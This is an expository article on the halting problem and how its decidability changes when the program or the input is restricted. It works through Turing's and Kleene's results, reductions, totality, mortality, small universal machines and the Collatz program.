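# The halting problem: what changes when the program or the input is restricted

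## What the halting problem asks, and why no program solves it

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. No program solves it. Every proposed procedure gives a wrong answer or no answer for some program and input. Logicians and computer scientists have used this theorem to prove many other problems unsolvable.

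The theorem concerns the full halting problem, in which both the program and the input can be anything. The problem is just as hard if the input is fixed and only the program varies, but some restrictions on the kind of program make it solvable. Deciding whether a program halts on every possible input is harder than deciding whether it halts on a given one.

Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing, but Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, never mentions halting. The machines in that paper take no input and print the digits of a real number forever. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, consider this printing problem so close to the halting problem that they find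 it fair to say Turing "essentially proved" the theorem. According to Petzold (2007), in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, the logician Stephen Kleene redesigned the machines to compute a single value and then stop, in lectures that began in 1941. Kleene's 1952 textbook contains the theorem in roughly its present form. The name comes from the logician Martin Davis, who recalled using it in lectures from 1952 and made it common with his 1958 book, though he defined a separate halting problem for each machine. Lucas Alba (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, divides the credit similarly but adds Alonzo Church, for whom termination was already part of what "computation" meant. In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey wrote to a journal that he had never seen a proof in print and had forgotten the details of one Turing once explained to him in a railway carriage.

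### Programs as texts, and machines that run them

A program is a finite text, and so is an input. One program can therefore take the text of another as its input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A program can also take its own text as input without paradox. For example, a program that counts the characters in a file can count the characters in its own text.

Turing represented each machine by a number. For a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, he wrote the table of rules as a string of letters and replaced each letter with a digit, which gave 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. The machine can be reconstructed exactly from this "description number". Because every program has such a number, we can arrange all programs in a single list as program 1, program 2 and so on.

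A theorem about all programs needs an exact definition of a program, and the usual choice is the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies either what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or that the machine stops. The machine below has two states, A and B. It starts in state A on the first of a row of 1s, with blank squares everywhere else, and it never changes the tape.

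| State | Scanned square | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | moves right, enters state B |
| A | blank | stops |
| B | 1 | moves right, enters state A |
| B | blank | moves right, stays in state B |

Suppose the input is 11. At the first step the machine is in state A and scans a 1, so it moves right and enters state B. At the second step it scans the other 1, moves right and returns to state A. At the third step it scans a blank in state A and stops.

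Now suppose the input is a single 1. The first step is the same, but it leaves the machine in state B on a blank square. The rule for state B on a blank square moves the machine right and keeps it in state B. The next square is also blank, so the same rule applies again, and the machine never stops. This machine stops when the number of 1s in the input is even and runs forever when the number is odd, so the question of whether it stops has an answer only when the input is specified too.

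Turing machines can compute anything a laptop can. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) treats Turing machines, Python and JavaScript as equivalent in what they can compute, since a program in any one of them can run programs written in the others. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no mechanical procedure can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. It is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but it is why people treat results about Turing machines as results about computation in general.

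The key idea in this subject is that one program can run another. A universal program takes the text of a program e and an input x, and runs e on x. Every Python interpreter is an example. Turing wrote out the complete rule table of a universal machine, and the textbook chapter gives an equivalent in fewer than twenty lines of Python. The code keeps the tape in a list. It looks up the current state and symbol in the table of the machine it is running, writes, moves, and repeats this until it reaches an instruction to stop. A universal machine can be much simpler than the machines it runs. One with fewer than 25 states can run machines with millions of states. The universal program stops with the same output as e if e stops on x, and otherwise runs forever.

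### Decidable, semi-decidable, reduction

Write H for the set of all pairs that consist of a program and an input on which that program stops:

H = {(e, x) : program e stops on input x}

The full halting problem is the problem of telling, for any pair (e, x), whether it belongs to H.

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some procedure stops with the right answer in every case. For example, whether a number is prime is decidable. A problem is semi-decidable if some procedure confirms every yes case in finite time and never confirms a no case, though it may run forever on a no case.

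H is semi-decidable, because a procedure can run the universal program on the pair (e, x) and output "yes" if the run halts. For pairs outside H, the procedure never outputs anything, and no amount of waiting shows that the run will never halt. The web tutorial *The Halting Problem* explains that this is why running the program to see what happens does not count as a solution.

Some endless runs can be detected by keeping a record of each step. If a machine returns to exactly the same state, tape contents and position as before, it will repeat the same loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the whole difficulty therefore lies in runs that neither stop nor repeat. The two-state machine above has such a run on the input 1, because it keeps reaching new squares, but its table makes it easy to see that it never stops. Other cases are much harder. A program of a few lines can go through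 the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

A reduction from a problem P to a problem Q is a computable translation that turns each case of P into a case of Q with the same answer. If P reduces to Q and Q is decidable, then P is decidable too, because a program can translate any case of P and then apply the procedure for Q. So if P reduces to Q and P is undecidable, Q must also be undecidable.

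Turing's printing problem shows how this works. Given any pair (e, x), we can rewrite e so that it prints a special symbol, used nowhere else, just before it stops. The rewritten program prints the symbol on input x exactly when e stops on x, so the halting problem reduces to the printing problem. The printing problem also reduces to the halting problem, because we can rewrite a program so that it stops as soon as it prints the symbol and loops forever wherever it would otherwise have stopped. A procedure for either problem would therefore give a procedure for the other.

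### The diagonal proof

Let f be any candidate for a program that decides H. It takes a program text e and an input x, it always stops, and its output f(e, x) is either "stops" or "does not stop". The proof does not depend on anything else about f, including how it works.

From f, build a program g. Given any text e as its input, g does the following:

1. It computes f(e, e), the candidate's verdict on program e running on its own text.
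2. If the verdict is "does not stop", g stops.
3. If the verdict is "stops", g enters an endless loop.

This g is an ordinary program whose text is the text of f with a few lines added, so it can be run on its own text. It first computes f(g, g), which takes a finite time because f always stops. If f returns "stops", g enters its loop and never stops. If f returns "does not stop", g stops at once. f has no other possible verdicts, so it is wrong about the pair (g, g) and does not decide H. Since f could have been any candidate, no program decides H.

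The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table with programs listed down the side and inputs along the top, both written as numbers. Suppose that, in the table below, f is right about programs 1 to 4 and g is program 5.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stops at once | **stops** | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| 2: loops forever | runs on | **runs on** | runs on | runs on | runs on |
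| 3: stops if the input is even, otherwise loops | runs on | stops | **runs on** | stops | runs on |
| 4: counts up from the input and stops on reaching 3 | stops | stops | stops | **runs on** | runs on |
| 5: g | runs on | stops | stops | stops | **?** |

The entries in bold form the diagonal, where each program runs on its own number. On input 3, g obtains the candidate's verdict on program 3 with input 3, which is "does not stop", so g stops. The row of g is the diagonal with every entry reversed, so g differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on. Since g is program 5, it would have to differ from itself on input 5. On that input, g does the opposite of f(5, 5), whichever verdict that is. The same problem arises wherever g stands in the list, because its row always crosses the diagonal.

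The textbook chapter turns the argument into a short Python function that takes any candidate halting checker and returns a program and an input on which the candidate fails. In one example, a crude candidate returns "does not stop" for any program whose text contains the word "while" or "for". The program that the function builds contains "while" because one of its two branches needs an endless loop. The candidate therefore returns "does not stop", which makes the program skip the loop and stop.

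Very little in the proof depends on Turing machines. It requires a programming language in which programs can take text as input, the candidate can be built into a larger program, and a program can stop in one case and loop forever in another. Hamkins and Nenu note that the same argument works for essentially any notion of computation. The argument does not apply to a language that lacks one of these features, such as one with no way to write an endless loop.

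The proof also requires f to return an answer for every pair. If f could run forever on some pairs, then g, running on its own text, might never get past step 1. In that case g would not stop, and f would not have returned a wrong answer about it. The theorem therefore allows a program that returns only correct answers but sometimes returns none.

No program can confirm every case of running forever the way the universal program confirms every case of stopping. Suppose a program c did so. Given a pair (e, x), one could run c and the universal program side by side, alternating steps. Either e stops on x or it runs forever, so one of the two would finish after a finite time, and seeing which one finished would decide H. Since no program decides H, c cannot exist. So the complement of H, the set of pairs for which the program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. When a run stops, the finite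 record of its steps is a proof that anyone can check. When a run never stops, people can often find a proof of that, but no single method finds one in every case.

### Every decider fails somewhere

The theorem is that every candidate f fails on at least one pair (e, x). The pair depends on f, because no single pair makes every candidate fail. For any given pair, either the program that always outputs "stops" or the program that always outputs "does not stop" is correct.

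Anyone who has f can find out what g does on its own text by computing f(g, g) and taking the opposite. A programmer could even repair f by adding a line that gives the right verdict for the pair (g, g). But the repaired program, f′, is a new candidate, and the same construction applied to f′ yields a new program g′, so f′ gets the pair (g′, g′) wrong. However many such lines the programmer adds, there will always be a pair that the latest version gets wrong.

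So the undecidability of the halting problem does not by itself show that any particular program is impossible to analyse. Programmers routinely establish that their loops terminate, and some programs contain no loops at all.

### Why time and memory have no limit

No real computer has an endless tape, but the model includes one partly because limits on time or memory change the question. We can decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible configurations, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. In principle we can find out which, although this may take an enormous amount of computation.

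People also usually want to know about a method rather than the device that carries it out. Long multiplication works for numbers of any length, and it remains the same method when the paper runs out. Similarly, a Turing machine has used only a finite stretch of tape at any moment, and the model adds only the assumption that more is available when the machine needs it.

The assumption also makes the theorem stronger in one respect, because even a candidate decider with unlimited time and memory fails, so faster hardware does not help. But the theorem also assumes no limits on the programs being examined, so it does not apply, without further argument, to programs that must work within a fixed bound.

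### A proof through Hilbert's tenth problem

A different proof suggests that halting is also hard to decide for programs less contrived than g, which exists only to contradict the candidate. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked, in the tenth of a list of problems, for an algorithm that would tell whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such algorithm exists, and there is none for solutions in non-negative integers either.

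For any polynomial D, we can write a program that tries every combination of non-negative integers in turn and stops at the first one that makes D equal to zero. For x² − y² − z² − 1 it stops at x = 1, y = 0, z = 0. For x² + 1 it runs forever. The program stops exactly when D = 0 has a solution, so a program that decided H would also give the algorithm that Matiyasevich ruled out. The search program does not read its own text or contain a copy of any decider. It does need a counter with no upper limit, because a counter of fixed size would end the search whether or not there was a solution.

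*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, April 2026) gives a version of this argument that has been verified in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. For each polynomial equation, Brossard constructs two programs that search for a solution. If a solution exists, one program stops when it finds it and the other enters an endless loop. If there is no solution, both search forever. A program that decided halting would give different answers for the two programs when a solution exists and the same answer when none does, so comparing the answers would settle whether the equation has a solution. Machine-checked proofs of the theorem are decades older. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a computer program through a proof for the language Pure LISP.

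According to Brossard, an advantage of the new proof is that it avoids both self-reference and the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or not true. For the halting problem alone, this advantage seems to me smaller than it sounds.

The diagonal proof does not need excluded middle either, because it divides into cases only according to the output of f, and f always produces one of its two outputs. Brossard's development still relies on self-reference indirectly. It takes the unsolvability of Hilbert's tenth problem as an axiom, and Larchey-Wendling and Forster's machine-checked proof of that axiom starts from the halting problem.

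Some proofs that Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable do not start from the halting problem, but they also use a diagonal argument. Davis (1973), in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem is Unsolvable*, lists all the sets of positive integers that polynomial equations can define, as D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and defines V as the set of numbers n that do not belong to Dₙ. V is not on the list, because if it were Dᵢ, the number i would belong to V exactly when it did not. Davis then shows that an algorithm for Hilbert's problem would put V on the list, so no such algorithm exists. This rules out a single algorithm for all Diophantine equations, which are equations for which only whole-number solutions count, but Davis adds that it "gives no information about the existence of solutions for any specific Diophantine equation".

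## When the input is fixed and the program is arbitrary

The halting problem remains undecidable when the input is fixed and only the program varies. In the fixed-input halting problem, we choose one input, such as the number 0 or a blank tape, and ask of every program whether it stops on that input. Whichever input we choose, this problem is exactly as hard as the full halting problem.

Some of the hardest cases are programs that take no input, such as the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. We learn nothing new about these programs by fixing the input.

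### Storing the input in the program

The proof is a reduction from the full halting problem. Let a be the fixed input. Given any pair (e, x), we build a program p that ignores its input, writes down x, and runs e on x. Then p stops on a exactly when e stops on x, so a procedure that decided the fixed-input problem for a could be used to decide H. The reduction in the other direction is trivial, because asking whether a program q stops on a is the full halting problem for the pair (q, a).

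Teaching notes from Harvey Mudd College show that halting is undecidable even for machines that start on a blank tape. If a checker BT could decide halting for these machines, it could be used to build a checker HC for any program P and input w. HC would construct a machine that writes w on the blank tape and then runs P. It would then apply BT to that machine and return BT's answer. HC would therefore decide the full halting problem, which is impossible, so BT cannot exist.

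The translation takes two lines of Python. Suppose that e is a text that defines a function called `run`, and that x is a whole number:

```python
def build(e, x):
    return e + f"\ndef main(y):\n    return run({x})\n"
```

Let e be a program that subtracts 2 from its input until it reaches 0. It stops on 4 and runs forever on 3. The call `build(e, 3)` returns this text:

```python
def run(n):
    while n != 0:
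        n = n - 2
def main(y):
    return run(3)
```

The new program starts at `main`, which takes an input y and never uses it. It runs forever on every y, because e runs forever on 3. If 3 were replaced with 4, the program would stop on every y. The function `build` always finishes at once, because it edits text without running e.

We can do the same to a Turing machine by adding states. The two-state machine described earlier stops when its input is an even number of 1s. To store the input 11 in it, we add two states, C and D, and start in C on a blank tape. State C writes a 1, moves right and enters D. State D writes a 1, moves left and enters A, the original starting state. The machine is now on the first of two 1s, as if it had started with the input 11, and it stops three steps later.

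The general result behind these examples is the s-m-n theorem, which Kleene proved in 1938. Write φᵢ for the function that program i computes. For a program with two inputs, the theorem provides a computable function s such that, for all i, x and y,

φ_s(i, x)(y) ≃ φᵢ(x, y)

The sign ≃ means that either both sides stop with the same result or neither stops. The function s takes a program and a value for its first input, and returns a program with that value built in. The name comes from the general version, in which the function stores m inputs and leaves n open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, this function is even primitive recursive, which roughly means a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start.

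For the halting problem, let u be a program with three inputs, e, x and y, that runs e on x and ignores y. Fixing the inputs e and x in u gives the program p used in the reduction. By the theorem, a single procedure produces p from any pair (e, x), as the definition of a reduction requires.

The division between program and input is a convention. A programmer can type a number into the source code instead of having the program read it from a file, and the computation is the same. Fixing the input therefore removes no cases, because every case of the full problem reappears as a program with its input built in. We also cannot list the answers in advance, because the list would need an entry for each of infinitely many programs.

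The same construction shows that deciding whether a program stops on its own text, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the diagonal halting problem, is as hard as H. This is true even though the diagonal problem has only one question for each program instead of infinitely many. Since p ignores its input, it stops on its own text exactly when e stops on x.

### Turing's machines start on a blank tape

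The first undecidability results about machines concerned a fixed input. In his 1936 paper, Turing defines the sequence that a machine computes as the 0s and 1s it prints when "supplied with a blank tape". He then asks two questions about such machines, neither of which is quite the halting problem.

Turing considers whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. He calls machines that are not circle-free "circular". The table compares both properties with stopping.

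| What the machine does from a blank tape | Stops | Prints a 0 | Circle-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| prints one 0 and stops | yes | yes | no |
| prints one 0, then moves right forever | no | yes | no |
| moves right forever and prints nothing | no | no | no |
| prints 1s forever | no | no | yes |
| prints 0 and 1 alternately forever | no | yes | yes |

A machine that stops is always circular, so Turing treated stopping as a kind of failure, but many circular machines never stop. Hamkins and Nenu warn that the word "circular" wrongly suggests a repeating loop. Their example is a program that prints one more digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2). If there were only finitely many such pairs, the program would be circular, even though it would keep testing larger numbers forever without repeating itself.

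Turing's proof that no machine can decide which machines are circle-free is a diagonal argument. Suppose a machine D could decide this. Turing combines D with the universal machine to make a machine that tests the description numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When it finds the nth circle-free machine, it runs that machine and copies its nth digit. Each stage ends, because a circle-free machine always prints another digit eventually, so the combined machine is circle-free too.

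The combined machine eventually reaches its own number. D must classify it as circle-free, say as the 50th such machine. To print its 50th digit, the combined machine must first run itself until that digit appears, so it never prints the digit. It is therefore not circle-free, and D cannot exist. Turing knew that swapping the 0s and 1s on the diagonal gives a shorter proof, but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

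The argument about printing builds on this one. Suppose a machine E could decide whether any given machine ever prints 0. For a machine M, let Mₖ be a copy of M that prints some other mark in place of the first k 0s. Then M prints 0 infinitely often exactly when M, M₁, M₂ and so on all print a 0. Turing builds a machine G that applies E to each of these in turn and prints a 0 whenever E determines that one never prints 0. G never prints 0 exactly when M prints 0 infinitely often, so applying E to G decides whether M does. The same method works for the symbol 1. A machine is circle-free if it prints infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s, so E could be used to decide which machines are circle-free. No machine can decide that, so E cannot exist.

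This argument uses E twice, once as part of G and once to examine G. Hamkins and Nenu point out that it is not an ordinary reduction, and that none is possible from the circle-free problem to the printing problem. The printing problem is equivalent to the halting problem, and the circle-free problem is harder.

### Stopping on some input and on every input

We can also ask about all inputs together instead of fixing one. It is decidable whether program e stops on input x within t steps. The harder questions come from putting "there is" and "for every" in front of this condition.

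A program stops on some input if there are an input x and a number t such that it stops on x within t steps. To confirm this, we work in rounds. In round n, we run the program for n steps on each of the first n inputs. If it stops on any input, we will see it stop in some round. Trying the inputs one after another could fail, because the program might run forever on the first.

This problem is exactly as hard as H. The program p built from a pair (e, x) stops on every input or on none, so it stops on some input exactly when e stops on x. Conversely, we can turn any program into one that runs the search above and stops when it succeeds, and then ask whether that new program stops.

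A program is total if it stops on every input, meaning that for every x there is a t such that the program stops on x within t steps. If we asked only about the first hundred inputs, the problem would be no harder than H, because we could run the program on all hundred and wait for every run to stop. We can't do this for all inputs, because there are infinitely many and the wait would never end.

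No procedure can confirm every total program, meaning every program that stops on all inputs. For any program e and input x, we can build a program q that, on input t, runs e on x for t steps. If e has not stopped by then, q stops; otherwise q loops forever. So q is total exactly when e never stops on x, and a procedure that confirmed every total program would also confirm every case of running forever, which is impossible. Nor can a procedure confirm every program that is not total, because a program p that ignores its input and runs e on x fails to be total exactly when e runs forever on x.

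Totality remains undecidable even with the help of an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about H. Computability theorists call such a device an oracle. Suppose that a procedure P could use it to decide which programs are total. A diagonal argument then leads to a contradiction:

1. Replace the device with guesses. At stage s, whenever P would ask whether some program stops on some input, run that program for s steps and guess "does not stop" if it is still running. Cut P off after s steps too, and take its verdict to be "total" if it has not finished. An ordinary program can do all of this. Write v(q, s) for the verdict on program q at stage s.
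2. P asks the device only finitely many questions about q before it finishes. From some stage on, the guesses for all of these questions are right and P has enough time to finish, so v(q, s) settles on the correct verdict.
3. Build a program d that, on input n, computes v(d, n), v(d, n + 1) and so on, and stops at the first verdict of "not total". Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.
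4. If d is total, it finds a "not total" verdict at or after every stage n, so the verdicts never settle on "total". If d is not total, it runs forever on some input n, so every verdict from stage n onwards is "total". In both cases the verdicts fail to settle on the correct one, which contradicts step 2.

The two levels of difficulty differ in how many searches must succeed. To confirm that a program stops on a given input, or on at least one input, we need only one search to succeed, and one finite run is enough evidence. To confirm that a program is total, we need infinitely many searches to succeed, one for each input. The device for H can determine whether any given search will succeed, so we could use it to confirm that a program is not total by checking each input in turn until the device reports "does not stop". If the program is total, the checking never ends.

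The device cannot determine whether this round of queries will end, because it works only on ordinary programs, and a program that consults the device is not ordinary. Turing could apply E to G only because E was assumed to be an ordinary machine.

The table uses the standard names for these problems, as lecture notes from the University of Porto give them.

| Question about program e | Form | Name | Answers that some procedure can always confirm | Decidable with a device for H |
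|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on x? | there is a t | K₀ | yes | yes |
| Does it stop on some input? | there are an x and a t | K₁ | yes | yes |
| Does it stop on every input? | for every x there is a t | Tot | neither | no |

"There are an x and a t" counts as one level, because a single search can go through all pairs of x and t. Difficulty increases when "for every" and "there is" alternate. In *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943), Kleene proved that each further alternation makes it possible to define properties that no formula with fewer alternations can express.

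The circle-free problem is on the same level as totality, since a machine is circle-free if for every n there is a t such that it has printed n digits by step t. We can translate each problem into the other. Given a program, we can build a machine that runs it on input 0, then input 1 and so on, and prints a digit each time a run stops. The machine is circle-free exactly when the program is total. Given a machine, we can build a program that, on input n, runs the machine until it has printed n digits.

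So Turing's first theorem concerned a problem harder than halting. Hamkins and Nenu note that this makes the theorem weaker, because a hard problem can be undecidable while an easier one is decidable. They add that Turing's diagonal argument did not need the full circle-free problem. To find the nth digit printed by the nth machine on a list, it is enough to know that the machine prints at least n digits, and deciding that is only as hard as H.

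### Stopping from every configuration

In 1966 Philip Hooper proved that it is undecidable whether a Turing machine is mortal. A machine is mortal if it halts from every configuration, that is, from any state, at any position, on a tape with any contents, including infinitely many nonblank squares.

Mortality is a stronger condition than totality. For example, suppose a one-state machine moves right whenever it scans a 1 and stops at the first blank. It stops on every finite row of 1s but never stops on a tape filled with 1s, so it is total but not mortal.

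The blank-tape reduction does not prove Hooper's theorem. It builds a machine that writes x and then runs e, but to be mortal, that machine must also stop when it starts partway through its program, after the writing stage, with arbitrary symbols on the tape.

Mortality is the stronger condition, but it is easier to confirm. Hughes (2026), in *Undecidability of Adjacent Equality for Insertion, Shuffle, and Crossover Language Operations*, sketches a proof that a machine is mortal exactly when there is a number s such that it stops within s steps from every configuration. Such a bound makes the machine mortal. Conversely, if there is no bound, then for every n some configuration leads to a run of at least n steps. In n steps a machine can reach only the squares within distance n, so for each n there are only finitely many combinations of a state and nearby symbols. The combinations that allow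 such long runs form a tree, where each branch extends the known stretch of tape by one square on both sides. The tree is infinite, but each point in it has only finitely many branches, so by König's lemma it contains an infinite path. That path describes a complete tape on which the machine never stops. *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by taking a limit of configurations with longer and longer runs.

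Mortality is therefore semi-decidable. For s = 1, 2, 3, ..., a procedure can run the machine for s steps from every state with every arrangement of symbols within distance s of the head, and confirm that the machine is mortal once all the runs for some s stop. A device for H would decide mortality, because it could determine whether this procedure ever stops. Each mortal machine reads at most a fixed number of squares, however long its input. Even so, no procedure can decide for every machine whether it is mortal.

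The infinite tapes are essential here. If all but finitely many squares must be blank, the one-state machine above stops from every configuration, but there is no common bound on the length of its runs. Gabor Herman proved in 1969 that this version of the problem is as hard as totality.

### Restrictions on the input that do help

Restricting only the input never makes halting decidable, as long as at least one input is still allowed. Given any program e and input x, we can build a program p that runs e on x. Since p ignores its own input, it does not matter whether we allow only short inputs, only even numbers or only a blank tape. To block this reduction, we must also restrict the programs so that they cannot store x or cannot run e on it.

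One way to restrict the programs is to limit their size. Storing 11 in the two-state machine took two extra states, and a longer input would take more. If we allow only machines with at most five states and two symbols, and start them all on a blank tape, there are finitely many cases. Any problem with finitely many cases is decidable. Busy beaver numbers concern machines limited in this way.

Halting also becomes decidable when the input limits the machine's memory. If a machine may use only the tape squares that its input occupies, fixing the input also fixes the amount of memory. The length of the input matters only because of this restriction.

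Limiting the instructions can also make the problem decidable. The web tutorial *The Halting Problem* uses a small language whose programs work on registers, which store strings of symbols. If programs may use only the two instructions that add a symbol to the first register, every program stops, so the halting problem for empty registers is trivially decidable. But the tutorial also shows that if programs may use every kind of instruction but only one register, the problem remains undecidable, even when that register starts empty.

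## When the program is fixed, or both program and input are

If we fix the program and let the input vary, the halting problem is trivial for some programs and as hard as the full problem for others. If we fix the input as well, only one yes-or-no question remains, and a single such question is always decidable, even when nobody knows the answer.

Davis's 1958 book defined the halting problem for a fixed program, a single Turing machine Z, in a passage that Hamkins and Nenu quote. An "instantaneous description" of Z consists of its state, tape contents and head position. Davis asked for a procedure that determines, for any instantaneous description, whether Z eventually halts if it starts there, and called this "the halting problem for Z". The book proves that some machine has an unsolvable halting problem. One such machine is enough to make the full halting problem undecidable, because a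 procedure for all machines would also work for that one.

### Total programs and universal programs

For a total program, the fixed-program halting problem is decidable, because a procedure can always output "stops". The two-state machine that stops on an even number of 1s is not total, but its halting problem is decidable too, because a procedure can count the 1s.

A universal program u is at the other extreme. Its input is a pair (e, x), stored as a single number such as 2ᵉ3ˣ, and it stops on that number exactly when e stops on x, so a procedure that decided halting for u alone would decide H. For example, a Python interpreter is one fixed program, but its halting problem includes that of every Python program. This argument moves the program into the input, which reverses the step we used to prove that fixing the input does not help.

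No procedure can tell from a program's text whether its halting problem is decidable. For any pair (e, x), we can build a program r that, on input y, first runs e on x and then runs u on y. If e stops on x, then r stops on the same inputs as u, so its halting problem is as hard as H. If e runs forever on x, then r never stops, so its halting problem is trivially decidable. A procedure that distinguished the two cases would decide H.

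### Programs of intermediate difficulty

The halting set of a program e is the set of inputs on which it stops:

Wₑ = {x : program e stops on x}

The halting sets of single programs are exactly the semi-decidable sets. Every halting set is semi-decidable for the same reason that H is. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the members of a set S, we can rewrite it to stop when it confirms its input and to loop forever where it would have stopped without confirming it. The halting set of the rewritten program is S.

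So the fixed-program problem can be as hard as any semi-decidable set, and no semi-decidable set is harder than H. In 1944 the logician Emil Post asked whether any semi-decidable set is harder than the decidable sets but easier than H. Such a set would be undecidable, but a device that answered every question about membership in it would still not be enough to decide H. Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently proved that such sets exist.

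Their method builds two sets, A and B, with a program that adds numbers to them over time and never removes any. Both sets are therefore semi-decidable. The construction has to satisfy an infinite list of requirements. For each program e, one requirement is that e must fail to decide A even with a device for B, and another is the same with A and B exchanged. To make e fail on A, the construction does the following:

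1. It picks a number x that is not in A and that no other requirement has used.
2. It repeatedly runs e on x for longer and longer, with the numbers added to B so far in place of the device, until e answers "x is not in A".
3. If that happens, it adds x to A, which makes the answer wrong. It also forbids requirements further down the list from adding to B any number that e asked about, and makes them start again with new numbers.

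If e never gives that answer, x stays out of A and e fails to give the correct answer. If e does give it, the answer stays wrong unless a requirement higher up the list later adds one of the forbidden numbers to B. In that case, the construction starts again on e with a new x. The first requirement never restarts, the second restarts at most once, and the nth at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times, so every requirement eventually succeeds.

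A device for either A or B does not make the other set decidable, so neither set is decidable. Such a device cannot decide H either, because a way to decide H would also decide every semi-decidable set, including the other one. A program with halting set A therefore has an undecidable halting problem that is easier than the full one. The known examples of such problems were constructed for the purpose. Undecidable halting problems found in other ways have generally turned out to be as hard as H.

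### How small a universal machine can be

In 1956 Claude Shannon asked for the smallest universal Turing machine, measuring size by the number of states and symbols. He showed that two states are enough if there are many symbols, and that two symbols are enough if there are many states.

Many of the smallest machines since then work by running tag systems, which are simpler than Turing machines. A 2-tag system acts on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, adds the symbols its rules give for that symbol to the end of the string, and deletes the first two symbols. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved that 2-tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, so a machine that can run all 2-tag systems is universal. Minsky used this result in 1962 to build a universal machine with seven states and four symbols.

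The table gives the smallest known universal machines and the machine sizes for which halting on arbitrary input is decidable, as reported in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011).

| States | Fewest symbols in a known universal machine | Symbols for which halting is decidable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none exists | any number |
| 2 | 18 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
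| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 |

With only one symbol, a machine's next move depends only on its state, so it must stop or repeat a state. The other decidable cases are harder to prove. Gabor Herman proved that halting is decidable for machines with one state, and Liudmila Pavlotskaya proved it for two symbols with two or three states. The two-symbol proofs assume that one entry in the machine's table is reserved for halting. Pavlotskaya also announced in 1973 that halting is decidable for two states and three symbols, and *Simulation of the Collatz 3x+1 function by Turing machines* (Michel, 2014) lists that case as decidable. But according to Neary and Woods, Pavlotskaya did not publish a proof.

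These results apply to arbitrary finite inputs. If the tape starts blank, halting is decidable for machines with 15 states and two symbols, because there are only finitely many of them. With arbitrary input, a single machine of this size can have an undecidable halting problem, and the universal machine in the table is an example.

The records also depend on the definition of the machine. Neary and Woods found universal machines with two states and four symbols, three states and three symbols, and six states and two symbols, but these start with an endlessly repeating pattern on the tape instead of blanks. They also never halt, so they do not show that halting is undecidable for machines of those sizes.

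In *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines*, Yokoyama (2026) cites the same records for ordinary machines and studies reversible ones, in which no configuration can arise from two different predecessors. Reversibility alone does not make halting decidable, because reversible machines can simulate all others. But Yokoyama proved that halting is decidable for every reversible machine with at most two states, whatever its number of symbols, if all but finitely many squares start blank. In a two-state reversible machine, the state records only which way the head last moved, so when the head crosses from one part of the tape to the other, it carries no information except that it has come back. Three states are enough for a universal reversible machine, and Yokoyama's has 600 symbols, down from the previous record of 36,654.

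For some very small fixed programs, it is not known whether the halting problem is decidable. Post studied one such program in the 1920s, a tag system that deletes three symbols from the front of a string at each step. It adds 00 to the end if the first deleted symbol is 0 and 1101 if it is 1, and it stops when fewer than three symbols remain. From 000 it reaches 00 and stops. From 1001 it goes through 11101 and 011101 to 10100, then to 001101 and back to 10100, so it never stops. *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021) describes the halting problem for this system as still unsolved.

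### The Collatz program

The Collatz program takes a positive integer n. If n is even, it replaces n with n/2, and if n is odd, it replaces n with (3n + 1)/2. It repeats this until it reaches 1, and then stops. On input 7 it computes

7, 11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1

and stops after 11 steps. On input 27 it takes 70 steps. The Collatz conjecture, also called the 3x+1 conjecture, is that this program stops on every positive integer. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) still treated it as open in March 2026.

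If the conjecture is true, the program's halting set contains every positive integer, so its halting problem is as easy as that of any total program. If it is false, the program runs forever on at least one number. The numbers it computes from that number either enter a loop that does not contain 1 or grow without limit.

If every run either reached 1 or entered a loop, the halting problem would be decidable, because we could list the numbers in a run until we saw a 1 or a repetition. The problem could be undecidable only if some runs grew without limit, and even then it might be decidable.

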